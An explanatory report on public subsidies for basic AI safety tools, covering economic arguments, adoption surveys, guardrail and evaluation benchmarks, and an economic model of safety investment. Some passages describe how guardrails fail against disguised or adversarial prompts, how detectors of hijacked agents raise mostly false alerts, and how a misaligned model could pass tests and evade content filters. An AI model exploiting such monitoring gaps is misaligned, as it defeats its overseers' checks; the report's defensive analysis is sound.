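# Public subsidies for basic AI safety tools

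## The proposal and the economic case for it

Proposed public subsidies for basic AI safety tools would give every company that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI), whatever its size, access to a basic set of tests, filters, monitoring software and guidance. A dental practice with a chatbot on its website could, for instance, run a standard test of how often the chatbot gives wrong medical advice. It could also add a guardrail, software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content, and get a warning when the chatbot's answers start to go wrong. Without a subsidy, the practice has to buy or build these tools, rely on whatever the maker of the underlying model has already included, or go without.

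The proposal covers model providers, which train AI models and sell or give access to them, and deploying firms, which build a product or service on a model that someone else usually made. It also covers the much larger number of firms that only use an AI assistant in the office. For these firms, the basic set is mostly guidance.

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted the full proposal. Existing proposals and programmes are partial, each covering one kind of tool or recipient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has drafted a tax credit for developers that do safety research in any of eight areas, including security, alignment and data privacy. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, would add a credit for buyers, so that a business subscribing to an AI service with a safety certificate would get back, say, 10% of the price. *Independent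 AGI Safety Companies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that governments fund separate companies that build only guardrails for very advanced AI. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll of specialists in AI reliability and security, recommends that the US Congress consider directly funding the most promising research. Its respondents rated an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement.

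Existing programmes are just as partial. *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026) reported that one of the scheme's first four competitions is for security testing of AI agents, though the government is buying for public services, not small firms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in total, for projects that safeguard societal systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares this kind of spending with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

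Helping firms adopt AI is a more familiar aim, and it is the stated aim of two UK initiatives. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) described a fund to train businesses and help them adopt AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) announced in December that 17 technology and finance firms would offer price cuts and free training.

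### Forms a subsidy can take

- Free public tools: a government builds a test or a piece of software, or buys it once, and lets anyone use it. Australia's National AI Centre sponsors a Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool, which *Discover your responsible AI maturity* presents to smaller organisations.
- Vouchers: a firm receives a fixed sum that it can spend only on approved tools or testers.
- Matching grants: a government pays in a fixed ratio to the firm's own spending, for example one public dollar for each private one.
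- Tax credits: a firm spends first and later subtracts part of the cost from its tax bill. A start-up with no tax to pay gains nothing unless the government refunds the difference.
- Reduced fees: a government lowers the price of a test or certificate. EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* describes such a cut for a first certificate in basic cybersecurity.
- Funding for toolmakers: the money goes to the people who write the tools, and other firms benefit only if the tools reach them.

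### When the benefit falls on other people

Suppose that a monitoring tool costs a firm $20,000 a year. (The dollar figures in this section are illustrations, not estimates.) The tool saves the firm $15,000, mostly in complaints and refunds. It also prevents $30,000 in losses to other people, such as customers who would have acted on bad advice or strangers whose data would have leaked. The total benefit is $45,000, so society is $25,000 better off if the firm buys the tool. But the firm itself would lose $5,000, so it doesn't buy it. Any subsidy above $5,000 would make the purchase profitable for the firm.

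Economists call the $30,000 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. The argument for a subsidy depends on these numbers. If the tool saved the firm $25,000, the firm would buy it without help, and the subsidy would be a gift to the firm. If the tool spared other people only $3,000, the total benefit would be $18,000, less than the price, and the subsidy would be wasteful. A government cannot observe these figures directly, and a firm that knows its own savings has a reason to understate them.

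An alternative to the subsidy is to make the firm compensate everyone it harms. The firm would then bear the $30,000 itself and buy the tool without public money. So the externality argument applies only to harm that courts, regulators and customers don't make the firm pay for.

A company's incentive to invest in safety may depend on its place in the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider selling access to several competing firms, and found that the provider may underinvest in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefit. Competition generally led the deploying firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, which weakens the case for a subsidy aimed only at them. But the model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and it represents accidents as lost reputation or a penalty, so it omits harm to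 bystanders who never find out they were harmed.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to exclude anyone from using. A stable climate is an example. A barrel of oil is not a public good, because the buyer who burns it uses it up and the seller can refuse to sell it to others. An academic journal behind a paywall is in between, since any number of people can read it but the publisher can shut them out. Economists call this a club good.

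*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to AI. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety. Each company can also wait for the others to pay, which is the free-rider problem. Arbel describes the same difficulty for inventors, since a lab that publishes a better safety technique has paid for research that its competitors then use for free.

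This reasoning is most convincing for new ideas. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and large upfront costs probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, but acknowledges that much safety work only marginally improves established techniques. Basic tools are mostly established techniques, but like new ideas, they cost little to copy. Once somebody has written a test or a guide, each additional firm can use it at almost no extra cost, and any price above that turns firms away without saving anybody much.

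Some items in a basic set are not public goods. A hosted monitoring service uses computing power on every message it checks, and a consultant can visit only one firm at a time. Blomquist and colleagues note that the benefits of safe AI may reach everyone while the tools and expertise behind them remain scarce or private. A government could still justify paying for the consultant because of the externality, but not on the grounds that the visit is a public good.

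Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it can spread abilities a government would rather contain. Basic tools carry less of this risk. Blomquist and colleagues say that alignment research and reliability improvements also make AI more capable, but judge that other safety work separates cleanly from capabilities. Their list of this other work is close to a basic set: detectors for harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, auditing tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls.

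The same paper gives a reason to start with the least protected. A disease outbreak can begin wherever surveillance is poorest and then cross borders, so everyone is only as safe as the weakest participant. Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to countries. Applied to companies, it would favour equipping small firms over adding to what large laboratories already spend. How well it applies to companies depends on the type of harm. A hijacked AI agent can attack other companies' systems, whereas the dental practice's chatbot mostly hurts the practice's own patients.

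Blomquist and colleagues also see a danger in the label. If everyone expects companies to pay for developing safety advances and then share them, companies may invest less. Talk of a shared global responsibility may also take pressure off the few developers most able to act.

### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

An evaluation, meaning a structured test of how an AI system behaves and how often it fails, takes about the same amount of work for a small firm as for a large one. If one costs $50,000, that is 5% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $1 million a year, but 0.005% for a firm that brings in $1 billion. The expense is negligible for the large firm, while the small one may skip the test or drop the product.

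The percentages alone do not justify a subsidy. The small firm's product probably reaches fewer people, so evaluating it prevents less harm, and $50,000 may be too much to spend. The case is stronger when firms can share an evaluation. If 1,000 small firms use the same model for the same purpose, separate evaluations would cost $50 million in total. A shared one would cost $50,000, plus whatever each firm spends checking its own set-up. No single firm has a reason to pay for the shared evaluation, because the other 999 would get it free.

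Actual budgets are stronger evidence for this than the invented ones. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found median AI spending of £2,000 in 2024 among firms that used AI or planned to and could give a figure. Few firms with a budget that size would buy a full evaluation, even at a 75% discount.

### What small firms do now

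For that survey, interviewers spoke to 3,500 British firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They found that 16% used AI, including 14% of micro firms, the smallest group, and 36% of large ones. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) put use at 21% of businesses later in the year. In Australia, *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reported some level of AI adoption at 43% of small and medium firms between December 2025 and February 2026. Much of the British use is simple. In the survey of 3,500 firms, 85% of adopters used AI to process and generate text, and few firms developed anything in-house.

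In the British adoption survey, 84% of users reported at least some human input or checking. But follow-up interviews found that the checking usually fell to whichever employee had used the AI, and only a few firms had a set procedure. About half of Australian users check outputs before they affect customers. Reading over a chatbot's draft is sensible, but it does not measure how often the chatbot fails.

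Surveys find lower figures for organised safety practice. DSIT found that 24% of British businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for managing its risks. A further 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, an industry poll, found that 48% of organisations monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, compared with 9% of small companies. Only 4% of small companies in the poll had several systems running, against 19% of large enterprises, so part of the gap may be because small companies had less to monitor.

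Two further British surveys offer evidence on why the rest hold back. Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI* summarises a poll of 1,320 small and medium firms, and *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* reports it in full. YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK?* covers businesses that already use software products.

| Survey | Cost | Skills | Interest or trust |
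|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, adoption survey | 23% | 60% | 71% see no use for AI |
| Saadeldin, non-adopters | no separate figure | 19% do not know how to use it | 65% distrust AI or want to keep human control; 54% see no relevance |
| Enterprise Nation | 53% | 46% | many want proof that it works |
| YouGov | 30% (cost of switching) | 29% (training) | 65% doubt its reliability; 51% worry about data |

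Cost ranks first in Enterprise Nation's survey but well down the list in two others. Enterprise Nation's result calls for some caution because the organisation runs a support service for small firms held back by cost and skills. A larger problem is that all four surveys are about obstacles to using AI, so they do not show why a firm that already uses it leaves it untested. Gradient Flow's poll is more relevant, and in it the most common barrier to good governance was pressure to ship quickly, which 45% of respondents named.

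The reason a firm has not adopted a tool matters because a subsidy only changes the price. If the firm knows that the $20,000 tool would save it $15,000, it needs a subsidy of a little over $5,000. A firm that has never thought about the risk, and so values the savings at zero, needs more than $20,000, so it would not adopt even a free tool if installation took a week. A firm with nobody who can read a test report needs someone who can more than it needs a discount. A firm racing to launch is short of time, and free software can take as much time to use as paid software. Where the obstacle is indifference, a legal duty or customer demand is more likely to work than a subsidy.

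The response to free cybersecurity guidance gives a rough idea of how firms might respond to subsidies for AI safety tools. DSIT reported that 58% of British businesses, when prompted, recalled seeing at least one piece of government advice or publicity. Of those, 38% said they had changed something as a result (about 22% of all businesses), while 46% said they had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier. Micro firms were less likely to act than medium-sized ones (36% against 49%). A working tool might prompt more firms to act than guidance does, but many clearly do nothing even when help is free.

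### Three tests for any programme

Additionality is the safety activity that firms would not have done without a subsidy. Participation figures do not measure it. Cyber Essentials, the British certificate mentioned above, requires basic controls in five areas. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five, while 5% held the certificate. If a government paid for certificates and only firms that already had these controls applied, the number of certificates could rise almost fivefold without any firm adding a control.

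Crowding out is the fall in firms' own safety spending when someone else pays. A firm that spends $20,000 a year on monitoring might receive a free tool worth $12,000 and cut its own budget to $14,000. Its total rises to $26,000, so $12,000 of public money has bought $6,000 of extra monitoring. This example shows, for one firm, the drop in private investment that Blomquist and colleagues worry about. ARI's draft tax credit includes a maintenance-of-effort rule, a common way to make recipients keep up their own spending.

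A selection effect is a difference between participants and others that existed before the programme and can be mistaken for its result. It usually makes a programme look more effective than it is, because careful firms volunteer first, but it can also do the reverse. Large British businesses are much more likely than the average to hold Cyber Essentials (35% against 5%). They are also more likely than micro firms to report a breach or attack (69% against 42%), perhaps because they are better at noticing one. Simply comparing certified firms with the rest might therefore suggest, wrongly, that certification leads to more attacks. A fair comparison needs firms that were similar in size and habits before the programme began or, better, a lottery that decides which applicants get the money.

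## What basic AI safety tools do and how well they work

A basic set of tools for a firm that deploys AI would have five parts: evaluation software, a guardrail, a red-teaming procedure, logging and monitoring, and an incident plan. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Some of these parts are plans or procedures rather than software. An incident plan can fit on one page, and a firm can do a first round of red-teaming in an afternoon with a list of things to try.

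### One chatbot, five tools

Imagine a travel agency with twelve employees and a customer chatbot. The chatbot runs on a model that the agency rents from a provider. It answers questions from the agency's terms and conditions, and it can look up bookings. (The agency and its figures are invented.)

Before launch, the agency runs an evaluation. An employee writes 200 questions that customers often ask, each with its correct answer, such as the baggage allowance on a certain fare or the last day to cancel for a refund. The software sends the questions to the chatbot, compares the replies with the correct answers and reports how many match. The chatbot gets 184 right, or 92%. The list of 16 failures is more useful than the percentage. Eleven concern refunds, because somebody loaded last year's terms, so the agency replaces the document and runs the test again. The measured failure rate is 8%,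 but with only 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%.

Since two correct replies rarely use the same words, a second AI model often does the grading, and it makes mistakes too. In *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), a panel of AI models labeled conversations as safe or harmful and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of user requests and 83% of replies. Grading answers about refunds is a different task, but someone at the agency should still read a sample of the grades.

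Next, the agency installs a guardrail. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes two kinds. An input guard checks the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output guard checks the reply before it reaches the customer. At the agency, the input guard stops a message that threatens an employee, and the output guard stops a reply containing another traveller's passport number. The output guard can catch a harmful reply to an innocent question, but the customer may have to wait while it checks the text.

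To red-team the chatbot, an employee spends an afternoon trying to make it promise a free upgrade, insult a competitor or reveal a stranger's itinerary. It reveals the itinerary, because it shows a booking to anyone who types the right surname. A guardrail would be a poor remedy, since the reply looks like any other booking confirmation, so the agency changes the look-up to require a booking reference as well. It then adds the attempt to the evaluation and repeats it on every later version.

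After launch, logging software stores each conversation with the time, the model version and the guardrail's result. Monitoring software uses the logs to calculate figures such as the share of customers who ask for a human. Suppose that share jumps from 4% to 11% one Tuesday. Staff can use the logs to find that the provider updated the model that morning and that the chatbot has since been telling customers about a cancellation fee that doesn't exist. The logs also contain personal data, so the agency has to restrict who can read them and delete them on schedule.

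The incident plan lists who may switch the chatbot off, what replaces it, who contacts customers and when to notify the data-protection regulator. The agency puts up a contact form, searches the logs for the 40 customers who received the wrong fee, and writes to them. It also adds a question about cancellation fees to the evaluation.

### How a guardrail decides

Most guardrails are classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories instead of replying to it. Iris Content Guard, a free classifier that Ovalle and colleagues built at the AI company Reflection, reads a conversation and gives its latest message 14 scores between 0 and 1, each for one kind of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or a breach of privacy. The software flags the message if any score reaches a threshold that the firm chooses. The classifier learned to score messages from about 167,000 examples and has no list of forbidden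 words. Some of the examples had labels from AI judges, and the rest had scores from a larger model.

A classifier can flag a safe message (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a missed case). *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another classifier, gives examples of false positives in which words like "charge" or "burn it down" were meant innocently. Suppose an angry but harmless complaint scores 0.55 and a real threat scores 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, a threshold of 0.7 flags neither, and only a threshold between the two scores gets both right. With thousands of messages, the scores of safe and harmful ones overlap, so no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

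Ovalle and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold of 0.5 and then choosing one using a labelled sample of the firm's own conversations, because false-positive rates may differ from those in their tests. The agency would need to read several hundred chats and mark each one as safe or harmful.

Some guardrails apply rules that the firm writes itself. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a free model that judges text against the user's definitions and thresholds. The agency could, for example, forbid advice about vaccinations. Mozilla.ai's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes software that gives the model the written policy and turns its answer into a verdict of "safe" or "violation". The software doesn't provide a score, so a firm that gets too many false positives has to rewrite the policy.

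Written policies are flexible, but gpt-oss-safeguard can struggle to apply several at once. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported 46.3% accuracy for the larger version on a test with multiple policies. This figure understates how accurately the model applies a single policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy in the test.

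### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that customers send the agency 100,000 messages a year and that 100 of them are harmful. The guardrail catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 8% of the alarms are real, even though the guardrail is working properly. Safe messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe messages produces more false alarms than there are harmful messages.

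A firm with no safety staff has to decide what happens to the 1,089 flagged messages. If an employee spends three minutes on each, the work takes 54 hours a year, nearly all of it spent on harmless messages. After a few weeks, the employee will probably stop reading carefully. If the software blocks every flagged message, nobody has to read them, but the agency turns away 999 legitimate messages to stop 90 harmful ones. That may be acceptable if blocked customers get a link to contact a human.

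The agency could also raise the threshold. If that cut the catch rate to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, there would be 70 true alarms and about 100 false ones. An employee could review those in about a day, but 30 harmful messages would get through instead of 10. The better choice depends on whether the harmful messages are mostly swearing or mostly attempts to steal bookings.

Real detectors can perform worse than the one in this invented case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure of how well it ranks attacks above normal activity, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the rate in the agency example, only 0.4% of alerts would be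 real by the paper's calculation.

### How guardrails score in tests

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who sold no guardrail of their own, compared 33 filters from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. One of their tests used 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 plainly harmless ones, with no borderline cases. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrails in *TRACE* on 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, some of them disguised. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guardrails on 79,331 pieces of text in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. The table also includes Ovalle and colleagues' results for their own classifier, which are not independent.

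| Test | Guardrail | Harmful text caught | Safe text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Waibl and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | PolyGuard 8B | 90.4% | 9.1% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 5% (limit set in advance) |
| Harsh and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0% | 46% |
| Harsh and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 27% |

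The zero in the first row comes from only 300 safe requests, so Waibl and colleagues put the upper end of the plausible range for the false-positive rate at 1.3%. At that rate, the travel agency would get about 1,300 false alarms a year. The test is too small to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, which is what a small firm most needs to know.

The 46% figure is probably too pessimistic. Harsh and colleagues took all their safe samples from one collection, which labelled text by an automated toxicity score. Text that scored just below the cut-off counted as safe, so many of the errors may be disagreements about borderline text. Customers' questions about baggage should be easier to classify. But Waibl and colleagues did not test on real traffic from a working product, and none of the other three tests used a small firm's own messages.

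Settings can matter as much as the choice of guardrail, so a small firm may get poor results from a good guardrail if it chooses the wrong settings. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the user can choose to count as harmful. Doing so raised the 8B version's detection rate from 82.3% to 94.9% in Waibl and colleagues' test. In Harsh and colleagues' test, it raised the 4B version's rate from 47% to 84% but also produced many more false positives. Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught only 18.3% of harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' test and wrongly flagged no safe ones, but Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma models flagged far too much safe text. ShieldGemma judges text against a guideline that the user supplies, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between these results.

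General-purpose guardrails also miss harms specific to one industry or law. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard filter in the table, uses test cases based on more than 150 policy documents. In its tests, 19 guardrails detected between 0% and 90% of violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Microsoft's commercial filter caught 0.3%. In *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026), three versions of Meta's Llama Guard missed about half or more of the unsafe prompts from education. Two of them let through a request for a way to cheat on a math test.

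Guardrails are weaker still against people who try to get around them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the guardrail with the best overall score classified 91% of public test prompts correctly but only 34% of 145 new ones. Its training data may have included the public prompts, in which case published scores overstate how well it would handle new attacks.

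A firm could also use a general AI model as the filter. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found that asking such a model whether a request was harmful worked better than the specialised filters then on the market. Waibl and colleagues later found that the best specialised filters match the best general models on plain requests and usually answer faster. But when a request is disguised, the specialised filters often react to the disguise itself. The typical one flagged about half of the harmless disguised requests, compared with 14% for the typical general model.

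Guardrails are cheap to run. Waibl and colleagues measured a cost of about $0.13 per 1,000 requests for the best one, or $13 for the agency's 100,000 messages, and a delay of about a fifth of a second. That price appears to cover only the time the hardware is working, so a small firm would need a hosted service shared by many firms to pay a similar rate. Even at several times that price, the computing would cost far less than 54 hours of an employee's time.

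### How well evaluation tools work

Much less evidence exists for evaluation software than for guardrails. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested a scanner that probes AI applications for common security weaknesses. The scanner found 75% of the weaknesses the researchers expected and reported no others. It missed three, each time because a limit on messages per visitor stopped the probing before the weakness could appear. These figures imply only 12 expected weaknesses, too few to show how well the scanner would work on other firms' systems.

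For most evaluations, a detection rate would mean little because the result depends on the questions asked. If nobody at the agency thinks to ask about refunds for cancelled ferries, the test cannot show that the chatbot gets them wrong. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, a tester in a programme of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, said that running tests was easy, but choosing them and interpreting the results was hard. Yifan Jia of AIDX Tech, another tester in the programme, stressed that testing a model is different from testing an application. The provider may have tested its model thoroughly, but it cannot know that the agency loaded last year's terms into the chatbot.

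Singapore's Project Moonshot and Britain's Inspect are already free, so the software itself is not the main obstacle. Singapore's Starter Kit also offers guidance on what to test.

### The work after installation

Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring reveal problems, while guardrails and incident plans reduce the harm those problems cause. The travel agency's red-teaming exercise, for example, protected nobody until someone changed the booking look-up. A firm that receives only tools that reveal problems may have an accurate list of faults but no one who can fix them.

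| Tool | What it does | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Reveals | An employee who knows the business writes the questions and updates them; someone with technical skill connects the software and traces failures to their cause |
| Red-teaming | Reveals | Staff repeat it after each major change; a security specialist is worth paying if the system can reach payments or personal data |
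| Logging and monitoring | Reveals | Someone checks the figures weekly and can tell a busy holiday period from a fault |
| Guardrail | Reduces | Someone labels a sample, sets the threshold, reviews alarms and repeats the work when the model or the customers change |
| Incident plan | Reduces | A manager keeps the contact details current and rehearses the shutdown |

Little of this work needs an AI researcher, but in a twelve-person agency it falls on people with other jobs. Some free software helps organise it. ROOST, a non-profit that builds online safety tools, gives away programs for investigating harmful content, but a person still has to make the decisions.

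Firms in the same trade could share some of this work, just as they could share an evaluation. One specialist could label a sample of travel enquiries and recommend a threshold for hundreds of agencies. Each agency would still have to write the questions about its own refund terms and list the people to call when the chatbot fails.

### Which risks the tools reduce

Guardrails are best at detecting toxic output and common misuse, such as a request for help with a scam email. Their training data covers these harms, and the requests are often undisguised.

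Content filters do much less about bad advice. A polite sentence with the wrong refund date contains nothing toxic for a filter to detect. Waibl and colleagues did not check facts in their test, because the filters are meant to recognise harmful intent and types of content, not errors of fact. For a travel agency or a dental practice, wrong answers are probably the most common harm. The better remedies are to evaluate the chatbot, keep its documents up to date and have it pass certain questions to a person.

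An output guard can catch a leaked passport number because the number has a recognisable format. It is less likely to detect that an ordinary-looking itinerary has gone to the wrong customer. Limiting which records the chatbot can look up is a more reliable way to prevent leaks, since it cannot reveal the others.

Basic safety tools do little about dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The best guardrail in Waibl and colleagues' test caught all 100 plain requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But a travel agency's guardrail covers only its own chatbot. The ability remains in the underlying model, and someone the guardrail blocks can try another product or download a model with no filter. Only the model provider can train the ability out or restrict access to it everywhere.

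The set also wouldn't reveal a model with misaligned goals, meaning aims its developers did not intend, because such a model could answer all 200 questions about baggage and refunds correctly. A content filter could miss these goals too, because it checks for harmful text and a model can pursue a bad aim in harmless sentences. Waibl and colleagues left loss of control out of their benchmark because they considered it inapplicable to this kind of filter. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a filter more to check, but Wu and colleagues found that guardrails were generally worse at judging this reasoning than at judging requests or final answers. The guardrails were also checking the reasoning for unsafe content, not for hidden aims.

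The risks from AI agents fall between everyday errors and these larger dangers. If the agency lets its chatbot issue refunds and send emails, a mistake or a hijacking costs money before anyone reads the chatbot's output. Spending limits, human approval for large refunds and good logs would help. The detection rates in the table provide little evidence about this case, because Waibl and colleagues and Ovalle and colleagues tested filters on text and did not test agents that act through other software.

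## Economic models of paying for AI safety

No government has tried the full proposal, so economists have used models to predict how companies would respond to it. These models show the direction of a payment's effect and the conditions that determine it. Most of the numbers in them are assumed, so they are of little use for estimating how large the effect would be in a real industry.

### One provider and several deploying firms

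Tsoy's model of one provider and several competing firms uses the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety to add for its own product.
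4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices follow from that.

At every step, each company knows what has already happened and tries to maximise its profit. Companies invest in safety by collecting examples for safety training, and each example counts as one unit of investment. The provider's examples make the model safer for every firm, while a firm's own examples help only that firm but suit its business better.

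### How much safety a firm wants

Each firm has a total amount of safety at which adding more stops being worth the money:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- k_m is the desired total, including whatever the firm gets from the provider.
- λ (lambda) is what one more unit of safety costs the firm.
- b is the accident cost that training can reduce, for each unit the firm sells. With one unit of safety it is b, and with K units it is b/K^β.
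- β (beta) measures how quickly accidents fall as safety increases. If β is 1, doubling the safety halves the accidents.
- A is the profit the firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one dollar. It is larger for a firm that sells more.

The firm's total loss from accidents is therefore bA/K^β. In an invented example, β is 1, bA is $1 million and a unit of safety costs $100. With 100 units, the firm loses $10,000 a year to accidents. The 100th unit saves it about $101 and the 101st would save only about $99, so the firm stops at 100. The formula gives the same answer, since the square root of 1,000,000/100 is 100.

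How much of this the firm buys itself depends on the provider:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k* is the firm's own investment and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the firm's business. If ρ is 0.5, then 3,600 of the provider's examples are as useful as 60 of the firm's own. The "max" is there because the firm's investment cannot be negative.

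### What a price subsidy does

Suppose the government pays half the price, so that λ falls from $100 to $50. The desired total rises from 100 units to 141, an increase of 41%, and the firm's accident losses fall by 29%, from $10,000 to about $7,100. Both percentages depend on β:

| β | Rise in safety investment | Fall in accident costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 21% |
| 1 | 41% | 29% |
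| 2 | 26% | 37% |

When β is low, a half-price offer looks like a success if the government counts purchases and like a disappointment if it counts accidents.

The subsidy also replaces some of the firm's own money. At half price, the firm spends about $7,100 on safety instead of $10,000, and the government adds another $7,100. Total spending rises by about $4,100, so each public dollar buys 59 cents of extra safety investment. The firm gains about $5,900 from lower spending and fewer accidents, which is $1,200 less than the government pays. The subsidy is therefore worthwhile only if other people gain at least $1,200 from the reduction in accidents. If their losses also fall by 29%, those losses must have been at least $4,100 before the subsidy for it to be worthwhile.

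All this assumes that the firm knows what accidents cost it. If it believes that bA is a quarter of the true figure, it wants 50 units instead of 100. A subsidy alone would have to cover three quarters of the price to bring it back to 100. Showing the firm its real losses would have the same effect and might cost much less.

### What a free baseline does

A free baseline works differently. Suppose the firm wants 100 units and receives 60 for free. It cuts its own purchases from 100 to 40, so the total stays at 100. The firm has no reason to buy the 101st unit, which still costs $100 and saves only $99. The result is complete crowding out, in which the firm saves $6,000 and its customers are no safer.

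Only a baseline above 100 units would make this firm safer. With a baseline of 120 units, for example, the firm would buy nothing itself and have 20 more units than it wanted to pay for.

A smaller firm may want only 30 units, because it has fewer sales at risk. If it receives 60, it stops buying its own but still ends up with twice as much safety as before, which halves its accidents when β is 1. Tsoy's main results assume identical firms, but in an appendix their costs differ and each firm has its own k_m, so the same formula covers this case.

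Suppose an industry has one firm that wants 100 units and ten that want 30 each, or 400 units in all. A free baseline of 60 raises the total to 700, and all the increase comes from the small firms. A half-price offer raises the total to about 566, with the increase spread across all eleven firms, and costs the government about $28,300. If the baseline is a test or a guide that firms can copy, the government pays for it roughly once. So the model supports a free baseline when the aim is to help firms that do little, and a price subsidy when the aim is to get more from firms that already invest.

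Tsoy's crowding-out result depends on the assumption that the provider's safety and the firm's add together, so that a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. This is plausible for two guardrails that catch the same messages, but less plausible for a free evaluation, which could increase the firm's own spending by revealing faults that the firm then pays to fix.

### Paying the provider or the deploying firms

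In Tsoy's model, whether it is better to subsidize the provider or the deploying firms depends on whether the firms add any safety of their own. If they do, the product ends up as safe as they want it to be, and subsidizing them raises that level. Subsidizing the provider would only replace safety the firms would otherwise buy, unless the subsidy raised the provider's contribution above the total the firms wanted.

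If the firms add nothing because the provider already supplies more safety than they want, offering them a small discount on extra safety has no effect, but a subsidy to the provider raises the total. This is more likely when the provider has many customers, since it earns something from each of them for the same investment. It may also be the more common case among small firms, since few firms in the British adoption survey developed anything in-house.

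A subsidy that makes safety cheaper for the firms also reduces how much money the provider's examples save them. The provider then cannot charge as much for the examples and may invest less. The total still rises, but the firms' own work replaces some of the provider's.

Paying the provider can also save money without making anything safer. Suppose ten firms each spend $100 on a unit of safety that the provider could supply to all of them for $300. The firms would save $1,000 between them. But if the provider can recover only 20% of that through its fees, it gets $200 and doesn't supply the unit. A subsidy of just over $100 would change its decision, and the industry would spend $700 less for the same level of safety. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

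### Subsidies compared with audits and fines

The formula for k_m contains b divided by λ, so doubling the penalty for accidents raises safety by as much as halving the price. A rule that requires 141 units, backed by audits, has the same effect on safety, but the three policies cost the firm very different amounts. The table uses the earlier example, with β at 1 and figures rounded to the nearest $100.

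| Policy | Units of safety | Firm's safety spending | Firm's accident losses and fines | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Price halved | 141 | $7,100 | $7,100 | $14,100 |
| Penalties doubled | 141 | $14,100 | $14,100 | $28,300 |
| Required minimum | 141 | $14,100 | $7,100 | $21,200 |

Tsoy finds the same trade-off. Audits and fines increase safety without a subsidy budget, but they reduce profits and may slow AI adoption. A very strict rule could make firms stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits but require funding.

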